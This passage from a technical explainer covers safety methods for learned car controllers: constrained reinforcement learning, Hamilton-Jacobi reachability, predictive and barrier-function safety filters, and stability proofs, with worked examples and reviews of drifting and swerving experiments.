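Researchers responded to Rohrs in two main ways, according to Annaswamy and Fradkov. Some required the input to vary enough to identify the gains. Others changed the adaptation rule, much as machine-learning researchers add penalties to keep weights small.

| Remedy | In an adaptive controller with a few gains | In a neural policy |
|---|---|---|
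| Projection | Stops each gain at the edge of a safe range | Hard to apply, since nobody knows a safe range for each weight |
| Dead zone | Stops updates while the error is no larger than the expected disturbance | Possible, but noisy rewards make the threshold hard to set |
| Leakage | Pulls the gains back towards chosen values | Becomes a penalty for moving away from a tested policy |
| Normalisation | Takes smaller steps when the signals are large | Becomes a limit on the size of each update |
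| Slow adaptation | Keeps learning much slower than control | Easy to apply, but too slow for ice |
| Varied input | Makes the gains identifiable | Requires exploration, with its own risks |

In the example from Rohrs and colleagues, projection could prevent the failure by holding $K$ below 10. To set that limit, the engineer would have to know that the danger begins near 17, which depends on the response that the model omits. A dead zone wider than the ripple would also stop the drift, but the controller would then ignore real errors of the same size. Vernade and colleagues note similar drawbacks for leakage and projection, which keep the parameters bounded but can leave a permanent error.

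In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues later used a form of projection to make adaptive control robust to unmodelled dynamics. Their result covers linear systems whose full state the controller can measure. A car near its handling limit is not linear, and its sideways velocity is hard to measure.

Neural policies fall outside most of these proofs because of how their weights affect the car. In the standard adaptive design, the tracking error depends linearly on the errors in the parameters. The designer can therefore choose an update that reduces a combined measure of both:

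$$U = e^\top P e + \tilde{\theta}^\top \Gamma^{-1} \tilde{\theta}$$

Here $\tilde{\theta}$ is the difference between the current and ideal parameters, and $P$ and $\Gamma$ are fixed matrices. $U$ falls while there is a tracking error but stops falling once that error reaches zero, even if the parameters are still wrong, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the controller will find the right gains. In a deep network, the effect of one weight depends on all the others, and the designer has no comparable rule for choosing an update that reduces $U$. A small change to the weights can also cause a large change in the command, so limiting the size of each update doesn't guarantee a small change in how the car drives.

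The theory applies better when only the last layer of a network changes. The adapted weights then multiply fixed features, as the gains do in an adaptive controller, and engineers can use projection and dead zones in nearly their original form. The drifting MPC with live updates had this structure, although its features only approximated the real tyres. Vernade and colleagues propose another approach, in which an RL policy chooses the movement and a conventional adaptive controller tracks it. On a simulated running robot, this combination performed well and kept adapting as the robot's dynamics changed. In a car, the policy would plan the path, and only the weights of a small adaptive controller would change on the road. Engineers have studied the failures of such controllers since the 1950s.

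## Can safety limits be built into the training?

Designers usually teach a policy to respect a limit by subtracting points when the car breaks it. They choose the size of the penalty, and the policy can learn to break the limit when the extra speed earns more points than the penalty removes. With a constraint, the designer instead sets the acceptable number of violations, and the training program searches for the best policy that stays within it.

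### Why a fixed penalty is a weak limit

Suppose that training could produce three policies, and that the designer accepts at most one crash in 100 runs.

| Policy | Reward per run | Crashes per 100 runs | Score with a penalty of $c$ per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 | $10$ |
| Moderate | 12 | 1 | $12 - 0.01c$ |
| Fast | 20 | 3 | $20 - 0.03c$ |

Of the three policies, the moderate one is the best that meets the limit. It outscores the cautious policy only if $c$ is below 200, and the fast one only if $c$ is above 400, so no penalty gives it the highest score. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, gives a similar example with a continuous range of choices. Designers can't easily check for this beforehand, because they would have to solve the constrained problem first. Even when a suitable penalty exists, finding it can take many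 training runs.

### From a budget to an adjustable penalty

The standard way to write down such a limit is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the car receives a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward $r_t$. The cost might be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the average return over many runs, $J_C(\pi)$ is the same discounted sum with costs in place of rewards, and $d$ is the budget.

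Most training algorithms can't handle a constraint directly, so researchers move it into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \big[J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big]$$

If a policy exceeds the budget, the inner bracket is positive, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes the total arbitrarily low. If the policy stays under the budget, the total is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, which leaves only the reward. If it uses the budget exactly, the bracket is zero and the total equals the reward for any $\lambda$. The best policy therefore has to stay within the budget.

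In practice the program alternates between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$. The term $\lambda d$ doesn't depend on the policy, so the policy maximises $J - \lambda J_C$, which is the reward minus a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost. The derivative of the objective with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_C - d)$, and a small step downhill gives the usual update:

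$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + K_I\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

The penalty rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under, at a speed set by $K_I$.

An adjustable penalty doesn't fully solve the problem of the three policies. At $\lambda \approx 333$ the cautious and fast policies tie, and both outscore the moderate one, so training would swing between them. A car that used the fast policy on a random third of its runs would meet the budget, with an average reward of 13.3, but few engineers would want to release it.

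### Damping the multiplier

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) shows that the usual penalty update is a form of integral control, and that it can overshoot like the integral term in a PID steering controller. The penalty grows until the cost falls to the budget, so it is highest just when the policy no longer needs correcting. The policy then becomes too cautious, the penalty shrinks, and the violations return.

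They added the other two PID terms. With $\Delta_k = J_{C,k} - d$ for the current excess, the program computes

$$I_k = \max(0,\; I_{k-1} + \Delta_k),$$

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P \Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D \max(0,\, J_{C,k} - J_{C,k-1})\big).$$

Suppose the budget is 1 and the cost falls from 3 to 2 to 1 over three updates. With $K_I = 0.1$ alone, $\lambda$ goes from 0.2 to 0.3 and stays there. With $K_P = 0.25$ as well, $\lambda$ goes from 0.7 to 0.55 to 0.3, so the penalty is strong at first and eases as the cost approaches the budget. The derivative term can act before the cost exceeds the budget. For example, if the cost rises from 0.5 to 0.9, $K_D = 1$ contributes 0.4 to the penalty.

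Stooke and colleagues tested this with PPO on simulated robots. With the usual update, the cost oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. Proportional control removed most of the oscillation. Raising $K_I$ also removed the oscillation, but $\lambda$ then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

### What a budget allows

If a constraint allows an average of 0.01 crashes per run, without discounting, a policy that crashes once in 100 runs meets it exactly. Over a million runs, that policy crashes 10,000 times. Because the constraint limits only the average, it also allows crashes to be concentrated in certain conditions. If 1% of the runs take place on ice, a policy can crash in every one of those and still satisfy the constraint.

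Discounting loosens the limit further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash 230 steps into a run counts about a tenth as much as one at the start, so a policy whose crashes all came that late could crash in one run out of ten and still meet the limit.

If the budget is set to zero, the usual update never lowers $\lambda$, because the measured cost can't fall below zero. Each crash during training permanently raises the penalty, and the policy may end up too cautious to be useful.

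The program also has to estimate the crash rate from a limited number of runs. If the true rate is 2%, twice the budget, about 13% of batches of 100 runs contain no crash, and after those batches $\lambda$ falls when it should rise.

The constraint is also not guaranteed to hold during training. Convergence proofs for these methods rely on $\lambda$ changing more slowly than the policy, so many intermediate policies may exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect. This is harmless in a simulator, but if training takes place on a real car, those policies would be controlling it.

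### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A cost that registers only crashes comes late. A car that slides towards a wall has not yet broken any limit, although no command may be able to save it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for finding such states. It starts with a function $h(x)$ that is positive when the car is breaking a limit and negative when it is not. The value of a state is

$$V(x) = \sup_{w(\cdot)} \inf_{u(\cdot)} \max_t\, h(x_t),$$

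where $u$ stands for the commands and $w$ for disturbances within known bounds, such as gusts or changes in grip. It is the worst violation that will occur if the controller does its best and the disturbances are as unfavourable as possible. If $V(x) > 0$, some disturbance forces a violation whatever the controller does.

For example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards a wall 40 m away and can only brake. With $\mu = 0.3$ it needs about 38 m to stop, so this state is safe. If the friction might be as low as 0.25, the car could need 46 m, and the same state is unsafe.

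The value obeys a recursion like the one that critics learn from:

$$V(x) = \max\Big\{h(x),\; \min_u \max_w V(x')\Big\}$$

Here $x'$ is the next state. A state is as bad as the current violation or the best achievable next state, whichever is worse. Classical programs solve this on a grid of states, which quickly becomes too large as dimensions are added. With 100 points per dimension, a problem with two dimensions, distance and speed, has 10,000 states, but one with six has a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that the grid method has been applied in practice to at most six dimensions. A car near an obstacle needs about six for its velocities, yaw rate, and relative position and heading, and including friction or steering angle would add more.

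A neural network can replace the grid, but the usual training method changes the problem. To make the learning converge, researchers discount the future:

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,h(x) + \gamma \max\Big\{h(x),\; \min_u \max_w V(x')\Big\}$$

Suppose $h$ is −1 now and will unavoidably jump to +1 in $n$ steps. The true value is +1, but the discounted one is $-1 + 2\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this turns negative at $n = 69$, so the network would learn to label an unavoidable crash as safe if it were 69 or more steps away, which is about three and a half seconds at 20 steps a second. Ganai and colleagues call the discounted form a good approximation of the reachability value, but not an exact one. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) still describes the link between reachability and RL as "not immediate".

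The learned versions also often leave out disturbances. Of the seven methods in the survey by Ganai and colleagues that learn without a model of the vehicle or robot, five assume there are no disturbances. Those five therefore don't account for the worst case, which is the main reason for using reachability.

Reachability can still tighten a constraint that otherwise limits only an average. Ganai and colleagues describe a method by Yu and colleagues that learns a separate multiplier on the constraint for each state. The multiplier settles at a finite value if a safe course exists from that state, but otherwise grows without limit, so that the policy is trained to minimize the violation regardless of reward.

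### A safety value learned from professional drivers

Jiang and colleagues, whose swerving tests came up earlier, combined reachability with a constrained policy. Five professional drivers in a Changan Deepal SL03, a production car, made more than 300 emergency swerves around a stationary obstacle. The researchers mirrored and shifted the recordings to get about 4.4 million samples.

Their function $h$ combines the gap between the car and the obstacle, each represented by a 5 m by 3 m rectangle, with the phase-plane stability condition given earlier. It takes a smooth maximum of the two margins, so a state counts as safe only if the car is both clear of the obstacle and stable.

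The researchers then trained a network to estimate the discounted value from the recordings. They gave commands that turned out safer than the current estimate four times the weight of those that turned out riskier. This was a compromise between learning from the drivers' average command, which would make many states look worse than they are, and trusting the best imaginable command, which would rely on manoeuvres that nobody had tried. In the resulting maps, the unsafe region in front of the obstacle grows as the speed rises from 10 to 15 m/s.

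The policy, trained in simulation with SAC and a PID multiplier, controlled only the steering, while a separate controller held the speed. The cost at each step was zero when the learned value was negative and rose to at most 1 as the value became positive, with a budget of 1.0 per run. A single step at full cost uses up that budget, and 20 such steps add up to about 18, so a policy can't spend long in the unsafe region without exceeding it. The reward also included fixed penalties for collisions, leaving the road and turning too far, which the constraint supplemented.

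Jiang and colleagues compared the full method with two reduced versions over ten random seeds, at $\mu = 0.3$. To reach the goal, the car had to pass the obstacle and get to a point 80 m along the road without leaving the road or turning too far.

| Training method (simulated full-size car) | Collision-free | Reached the goal | Mean steering angle (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned safety value and PID multiplier | 100% | 100% | 0.093 |
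| Current margin $h$ instead of the learned value | 100% | 70% | 0.103 |
| Learned safety value and usual multiplier | 100% | 90% | 0.115 |

All three versions avoided every collision, possibly because they shared the collision penalty. The learned value seems to have helped the car straighten out and return to its lane afterwards. But if each seed was one run, the full method succeeded ten times and the others seven and nine times, and differences that small could be chance.

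The researchers then tested the policy in the production car at about 15 m/s, on a surface with $\mu$ of about 0.3 and with ESC switched off. The baseline planned a collision-free path and followed it with an MPC.

| Real production car | Learned policy | Planner with MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Peak yaw rate | 15.5°/s | 32.1°/s |
| Peak sideways velocity | 0.67 m/s | 1.24 m/s |
| Peak steering angle | 5.0° | 11.3° |
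| Average steering rate | 5.1°/s | 9.1°/s |

At this speed and friction, the tyres can sustain a yaw rate of only about 11°/s in a steady bend. Both cars briefly exceeded that rate, but the MPC's car exceeded it by much more and needed a sharper correction after the obstacle. The MPC's car still avoided the obstacle and, by the researchers' own measure, stayed stable throughout. The policy's advantage was therefore a calmer manoeuvre with larger margins. Some of that advantage may come from the baseline's planned path, which the MPC had to follow, rather than from the MPC itself.

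This is good evidence that a policy trained under a safety constraint can work on a full-size car with little grip. It is weaker evidence that the car was safe in the sense of reachability, because the safety value is an approximation. The value is defined for the worst possible disturbance, but the network learned only from the next states that the drivers recorded, without searching for worse ones. Small errors can also build up. Jiang and colleagues prove that an error of $\epsilon$ in each update can cause an error of up to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in the final value, which is 100 times as large with their discount factor. On the real car, the worst value along the policy's path was −0.031, so an error of about 0.0003 per update could, in the worst case, hide an unsafe state.

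The test was also narrow. The obstacle stood still on a straight road, and the policy had been trained at the same level of friction as the test surface. The paper reports only one comparison on the real car, so the variation between runs is unknown. The researchers list moving obstacles and changing grip as future work.

### Training for the probability of staying safe

A designer can avoid both penalties and budgets by making safety the whole objective. Hoshino, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Drifting Based on Maximal Safety Probability Learning*, trained a policy to maximise

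$$\Psi^\pi(\tau, x) = \Pr\big[\,x_k \in \mathcal{C} \text{ at every step up to time } \tau\,\big],$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of safe states, here those in which the car is within 8 m of the centreline. The policy gets a reward of 1 if the car is still safe when the time $\tau$ runs out, and 0 otherwise. The average of a number that is either 0 or 1 is the probability of a 1, so the critic's estimate of the return is also an estimate of the probability of staying safe.

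Such a rare reward makes learning slow. Under a given vehicle model, however, the probability must satisfy a differential equation, so the researchers added a term to the critic's training that penalises departures from it. The critic could then learn something about states between the rewards.

The policy had to keep the throttle at 60% or more, because otherwise it could have stayed safe by not moving. In all 20 test runs in the CARLA simulator, the car entered a bend at 30 m/s (108 km/h), already at 20 to 25° of sideslip, and drifted around it without leaving the track. The reward did not include drifting. These results are encouraging, but 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. Hoshino and colleagues also picked the best policy from several training runs, some of which had failed completely. In an easier cornering task, the estimated probabilities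 differed between training runs, and the researchers left checking their accuracy to later work.

Hoshino and Nakahira (2026) made that check in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*. Their policy maximises the probability of reaching a steady drift before losing control, for example by spinning or leaving the road. The problem has eight dimensions, including the remaining time and a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 0.6. They trained with TD3, an off-policy actor-critic method, and phased in the differential equation only once the policy worked.

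A one-dimensional test problem with a known solution showed why the order matters. Training on the equation alone failed in six of ten attempts. In those six, the critic satisfied the equation about as well as in the successful attempts, but with a nearly trivial solution that didn't match the actual outcomes. TD3 alone found a good policy every time but estimated the probabilities less accurately. The combination succeeded in all ten attempts and was as accurate as the successful equation-only attempts.

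The drifting task also showed that the phase plane, which plots only sideslip and yaw rate, can make a failure look like a recovery. From one starting state, both values moved towards the target drift while the car moved too far from its path to reach the target. The learned probability was correctly low.

Hoshino and Nakahira compared the learned probabilities with the results of many simulated drives. The mean squared error was 0.0586, compared with 0.0657 for TD3 trained with a fixed time horizon. An error of 0.0586 means the estimates were typically off by about 24 percentage points, so a state with an estimated 90% chance of success might really have a chance of about 66%. The estimates are accurate enough to tell many hopeless states from recoverable ones, but far too imprecise to show that a car crashes less than once in 100 runs. The simulations also used the researchers' own vehicle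 model and random disturbances, so even perfect estimates would apply to that model and not to a real road.

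## Can a safety filter keep a learned controller within limits?

Training under a constraint can make dangerous commands rare, but it doesn't block those the policy still issues. A safety filter is a separate layer between the policy and the actuators that checks each command and changes it if the car could otherwise cross a limit, such as the edge of the road. The check doesn't depend on how the policy works, so any guarantee also covers a badly trained policy.

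### Switching to a backup controller

The simplest filter switches to a backup controller $\kappa_b$, such as a program that brakes as hard as the tyres allow. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to a 1998 scheme in which a reliable controller took over when experimental software failed.

Engineers first work out a set $\mathcal{S}_b$ of states from which the backup can keep the car within its limits. The filter then uses a model $f$ of the car to predict the state that the policy's command would lead to:

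$$u = \begin{cases} \pi(x) & \text{if } f(x,\pi(x)) \in \mathcal{S}_b, \\ \kappa_b(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The filter keeps the car within the limits if every state in $\mathcal{S}_b$ is within them and the backup never takes the car out of $\mathcal{S}_b$. At each step, either the policy's command leads to another state in the set or the backup keeps the car there. A car that starts in the set therefore stays in it, as long as the model is right.

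The change of command can be abrupt, and a single backup may suit only a few situations. *A Learning-Based Framework for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) describes a program that learns to choose among several backups, so the filter interferes less with what the driver wants.

### The predictive safety filter

A predictive safety filter plans a new backup at every cycle. It solves the same kind of problem as an MPC, but with a different objective:

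$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - \pi(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_0 = x, \;\; x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i), \;\; x_i \in \mathcal{X}, \;\; u_i \in \mathcal{U}, \;\; x_N \in \mathcal{S}_f$$

The objective includes only the first command. The remaining commands need only bring the car to a known safe set $\mathcal{S}_f$ without breaking a limit on the way. If such a plan can start with the policy's command, the filter passes that command on unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the closest command that can start such a plan.

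The guarantee requires a controller that can keep the car in $\mathcal{S}_f$ indefinitely with commands the actuators can carry out. After the car carries out the first command of a plan, the rest of the plan is still valid, and this controller adds one more step at the end. So if a plan exists at the start, one exists at every later cycle.

The filter's plan can be short if the safe set is large. Tearle and colleagues' filter planned only 0.75 seconds ahead for a 1:28-scale car, because its safe set included states in which the car was moving. From these states, a simple feedback law could hold the car near the centreline of a bend at constant speed. An optimisation program searched 1,000 times for a state in the set from which the car would leave it, and found none.

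The theory doesn't fully cover the real car, though. The safe set is valid only while the track's curvature stays constant, and the program treated the track edges and the safe set as strong preferences so that a solution always existed. The car still stayed on its 0.8 m wide track when a person using a joystick deliberately steered it towards the wall. The researchers also used the filter while a neural network learned on the car to imitate an MPC. The filter intervened repeatedly in the first round of training and hardly at all a few rounds later.

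### The control barrier function

Another design limits how fast a safety margin may shrink. Let $h(x)$ be a margin that is positive while the car is within its limits and zero at the edge. (This is the opposite of the sign used for reachability above.) The filter requires

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x).$$

The inequality lets the margin fall quickly far from the edge, slowly near it, and not at all at the edge. In the worst permitted case, the margin decays as $h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$, which never reaches zero. The filter picks the command closest to $\pi(x)$ that satisfies the inequality. For most vehicle models, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve very quickly.

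A function $h$ for which this works is called a control barrier function. At every safe state, the car must be able to carry out at least one command that satisfies the inequality. But the usual theorem allows commands of any size. *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety* (Dallas, Talbot and colleagues, 2025) states the theorem in this form and leaves actuator limits out of its filter because the test car had fast actuators.

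Finding a good $h$ is the difficult part. If $h$ is the distance to the edge of the road, a car in the middle of its lane has the largest margin even when it is going far too fast for the next bend. Konda, Squires and colleagues avoid this problem by deriving the barrier function from a planned evasive manoeuvre, so the margin reflects what would happen if the car began the manoeuvre now.

### A braking filter

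Suppose that a car travels at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle at distance $D$, and that the evasive manoeuvre is full braking. The stopping distance is $v^2/(2\mu g)$, and the margin is

$$h = D - \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}.$$

From 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car needs about 51 m to stop on a dry road ($\mu = 0.9$) and 153 m at $\mu = 0.3$. On the dry road, a filter that switches to full braking does not intervene until the obstacle is 51 m away. A predictive filter that can only brake, and whose safe set is standing still, intervenes at nearly the same point, but its plan has to cover the 3.4 seconds that the stop takes.

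The barrier filter starts earlier and brakes more gently at first. If the car brakes at a rate $b$, the margin changes at the rate $\dot{h} = -v + vb/(\mu g)$. Putting this into the inequality gives

$$b \ge \mu g\left(1 - \frac{\gamma h}{v}\right).$$

With $\gamma = 1$ per second, the filter begins to brake when the margin falls to 30 m, 81 m from the obstacle. At the same speed, a margin of 15 m requires half of full braking, and a margin of zero requires full braking.

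Now suppose that the filter assumes $\mu = 0.9$ but the road is slippery, with $\mu = 0.3$. The switching filter brakes at 51 m, and the tyres supply a third of the expected force. They therefore remove a third of the car's kinetic energy, so $v^2$ falls from 900 to 600 and the car reaches the obstacle at about 24.5 m/s (88 km/h). The barrier filter's earlier start helps only a little, since the car still arrives at about 21 m/s. In general, if the switching filter overestimates the friction, the impact speed is

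$$v_{impact} = v\sqrt{1 - \frac{\mu_{true}}{\mu_{assumed}}}.$$

Because of the square root, even a small overestimate of friction leads to a high impact speed. If the true friction is 10% below the assumed value, the car hits the obstacle at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h).

A filter that always assumed $\mu = 0.3$ would avoid these collisions, but on a dry road it would start braking 102 m earlier than necessary. Drivers would find that hard to accept, and the filter would take over from the policy whenever a queue came into view.

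### A predictive filter for a drifting car

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) used a filter while a policy learned to guide a drifting car. Every 0.1 seconds, the policy chooses a curvature for the car to follow and an estimate of the road's friction. A model predictive controller then calculates the matching drift and sets the steering and the force at the rear tyres.

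The filter acts only on the curvature $\kappa$. It minimises

$$W(\kappa_0 - \kappa_{RL})^2 + R\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} (\Delta\kappa_i)^2$$

over ten steps, where $\kappa_{RL}$ is the policy's choice and $\Delta\kappa_i$ the change in curvature from one step to the next. The predicted car has to stay within 1.5 m of the path and within 0.2 radians (11°) of its direction.

Early in training, the filter changed the policy's choices heavily, yet the car still drifted so far from the path that the program ended the runs early. There are two likely reasons, both in the filter's design. Its plan doesn't have to end in a safe set, so the argument that a plan will always exist doesn't apply. Its model also holds speed, sideslip and yaw rate constant, so its forecast leaves out how the car responds to a new curvature. Later in training, the policy made safer choices, the runs lasted longer and the filter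 made smaller corrections.

After training, Zhou and colleagues compared the system with a policy that had trained and driven without a filter. Over an 18-second drift, the filter reduced the average distance from the path by 26% and the average heading error by 42%. They don't report how often either car exceeded the 1.5 m limit, so it's unclear whether the filter reduced violations. All the tests took place in the CarSim vehicle simulator, and the researchers plan to continue on a scale car.

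### A supervisor around a simple steering law

Lelkó and Németh (2025), in *Safe Robust Framework for Reinforcement Learning-based Control of Indoor Vehicles*, tested a simpler arrangement on a real scale car in Budapest. A hand-designed controller steers in proportion to the distance from the path and the heading error:

$$u_R = -(P_1 e_y + P_2 e_\psi)$$

A supervisor applies the policy's steering command if it lies within $\Delta_{max}$ of $u_R$, and otherwise applies the nearest value within that range. The supervisor needs no forecast and almost no computing time.

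Lelkó and Németh use a linear model without tyre slip to show that the hand-designed controller is stable for any positive gains. They treat the policy as a bounded disturbance to that controller. Like the bounded corrections discussed earlier, the policy can still hold the car up to $\Delta_{max}/P_1$ away from the path. If that distance exceeds half the width of the track, the car can leave the track even when the supervisor works as designed.

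In simulation, the hand-designed controller lapped in 28.4 seconds, the policy in 22.2 and the supervised policy in 22.7. On the real car, at 1.5 m/s, the policy alone cut one corner and left the track there almost every time, while the supervised policy stayed on. On a second track, marked with cones, the policy left the track on its second lap. The supervised car finished both laps, with a lap time 9.5% longer. Two laps are little evidence of safety, especially at a speed where the tyres hardly slip. Near the handling limit, the hand-designed controller could also be wrong, and the supervisor would still keep the policy close to it.

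### When the friction estimate is wrong

The braking example covers one manoeuvre with no steering. The best evidence for cornering comes from *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026). Its filter tests 129 possible commands at each cycle and, among those that satisfy a barrier condition, applies the one closest to the original command. A neural network trained by reachability computes the margin, using the friction coefficient as one of its inputs.

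In simulation, the researchers paired the filter with a deliberately bad controller that left the track in every run without the filter. They then gave the filter the wrong friction coefficient and did 30 runs for each combination.

| True friction | Friction the filter assumed | Simulated runs that left the track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | 0% |
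| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |

Errors of up to about 0.1 in the friction coefficient did no harm. When the true coefficient was 0.92, an error of 0.3 in either direction made about 90% of the runs fail. The coefficient differs by about 0.6 between dry asphalt and snow.

Unlike in the braking example, assuming too little grip was also dangerous. This is probably because the car responds more strongly to steering than the filter's model predicts, so a correction meant to keep it on the track can carry it across the track. But on the more slippery road, overestimating the grip was much worse than underestimating it.

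Sahin and colleagues then tried the filter on a full-size electric car on dry pavement. They told a professional driver to leave a marked course, at speeds up to 20.8 m/s and accelerations up to about 1 g. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time, often reversing the steering near the edge, and the car's centre of gravity never left the course. The limit did not cover the bodywork, which extends nearly a metre further on each side of a typical car. The car also stayed within the limit when the filter assumed friction values from 0.80 to 1.00, the range that caused no failures in simulation, on a surface with an actual value of 0.92. They did not test the larger friction errors on the car, and the commands came from a human or a classical controller, not from a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

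One remedy is to check each command against a range of friction values and use the smallest margin. In tests by Sahin and colleagues, doing this with a range of ±10% reduced the car's speed by about 3% on unfamiliar simulated tracks. Covering everything from asphalt to snow would slow the car far more. Another remedy is to correct the model during the drive. *An observer robustified control barrier function filter for vehicle control* (2024) describes a filter that estimates the errors in its vehicle model and detects when the tyres reach their limit. That should help in a long slide, but in the braking example the filter would detect the ice only once the car braked at 51 m, too late to stop in time.

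### When no command is safe

At that point the filter's problem has no solution, but the program still has to send a command to the wheels. A gust, a collision or a patch of ice can put a car in the same position even if the filter has worked perfectly until then.

Dallas and colleagues added a slack variable so that the filter always returns a command, even if that command violates the inequality and incurs a large penalty in the objective. Tearle and colleagues softened their limits for the same reason. However, a soft limit no longer guarantees anything. When none of the 129 commands passes, the filter of Sahin and colleagues switches to a recovery policy that was trained alongside the margin. The car then depends on an unchecked neural network in the most dangerous states.

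### Filters that forbid the manoeuvre that would save the car

A filter allows only actions that its backup can recover from. In the braking example on the slippery road, full braking from 51 m away ends in a collision at 24.5 m/s. If the car instead used all its grip for steering, it could move about 4 m sideways in the 1.7 seconds before reaching the obstacle. That is enough to pass a stationary car if the next lane is free and there is room to straighten out. A filter whose only backup is braking would override a policy that tried this.

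The same objection applies to drifting. A filter that keeps the car in the region where it is stable without intervention, as ESC does, would prevent the large sideslip angles that some recoveries need. Dallas and colleagues therefore drew a larger safe set. It is an ellipse in the phase plane,

$$h = d - (a\beta^2 + b\beta r + c r^2) \ge 0,$$

with positive constants $a$ to $d$. The ellipse contains states in which the car would spin if left alone, but from which full counter-steering without throttle can still recover it. The commands in their model are the rates at which steering and torque change, and these affect only the second derivative of $h$. The inequality therefore becomes

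$$\ddot{h} + p_1\dot{h} + p_0 h \ge 0.$$

The filter was tested on a full-size car with a human driver. The car's computer controlled each wheel separately so that the car moved as if the friction coefficient were 0.3. The filter barely intervened during steady drifts. Near the edge of the ellipse, it added as much as 5.5 radians of counter-steer at the steering wheel, or about 21° at the front wheels, and reduced the torque. In a simulation of one stretch using only the driver's commands, the car spun.

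A filter can therefore allow drifting if the designers know which drifts are recoverable. The ellipse depends on friction, which this filter treated as constant. It also doesn't account for the road's edges, so the car could leave the road during a controlled drift. *Safe stability envelopes and shared control for active vehicle safety* describes an MPC-based filter that enforces both stability and road limits. The researchers tested it on a full-size car in steady circular drifts.

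### Computing time

Forecasting makes a filter less short-sighted but usually slower. The drifting filter took less than 50 microseconds per command on average, because it solves a small quadratic program and makes no forecast. The predictive filter of Tearle and colleagues ran 80 times a second on a laptop beside the track. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the policy and filter together took less than a third as long as an MPC planner, but the MPC that carried out their commands took 48 of the 50 milliseconds in each control step.

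Designers can reduce computation during driving by moving the forecasting into training, as RL does for control. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, trained a network to estimate the smallest margin over the next few seconds. On a full-size car with a human driver, their filter took about 3 milliseconds per command and cut the speed from 13.5 to 9.7 m/s before a tight bend. However, the network is only an approximation. In simulation, its failure rate was still 8% after the longest training, and higher when it had to forecast further ahead.

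### Policies that come to rely on the filter

If the filter corrects every dangerous command during training, the policy may never learn to avoid giving them. In the system Zhou and colleagues built, for example, the training program records the policy's original command together with the reward that followed the corrected one. A dangerous command can therefore earn the reward of a safe one, and the reward includes no penalty for needing a correction.

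The corrections shrank during training anyway, so the policy did not rely completely on the filter. Zhou and colleagues suggest that, after enough training, engineers could leave the filter out to save time. They do not report testing the trained policy without it, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain. Subtracting reward for each correction is the safer remedy. Zhou and colleagues cite work on drones by Bejarano and colleagues, in which combining a filter with these penalties and resets to safe states almost eliminated violations.

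### Staying within limits without reaching the goal

A safety filter can keep a car within limits without ensuring that it makes progress. If a policy keeps driving straight at an obstacle, the filter can stop the car in front of it and leave it stuck there. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, warn that barrier filters can create such unwanted resting points even when the original controller is stable. The filters can also make the system circle endlessly or drift away without bound. In simulation, the researchers removed some of these resting points by tuning the controller and the filter together, but their method covers only linear systems. Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, add a separate stability condition to the predictive filter's optimisation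 problem. They demonstrate it on a driver-assistance task in which the car has to settle onto a reference trajectory.

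## Can the stability of a learned controller be proved?

A controller can keep a car within its limits and still fail to return it to its path after a disturbance. Engineers need a proof of stability to show that the car will return. Computers can now produce such proofs for small neural networks in a few seconds to a few days. But each proof covers only one controller with fixed weights and one model of the vehicle. Some papers claim a guarantee on much weaker evidence.

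### Stability and Lyapunov's conditions

Let $x$ be the car's error, such as its distance and heading relative to the path, so that $x = 0$ is the target. The target is stable if the error stays within any chosen bound, provided it starts small enough. A car that keeps whatever offset it has meets this definition without ever returning to the path. Asymptotic stability also requires the error to shrink to zero, but sets no deadline. Exponential stability sets a minimum pace:

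$$\|x_t\| \le C\,\eta^t\,\|x_0\|, \qquad 0 < \eta < 1$$

The constant $C$ lets the error grow at first, for example when a car has to swing wide before it straightens out. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the error goes to zero.

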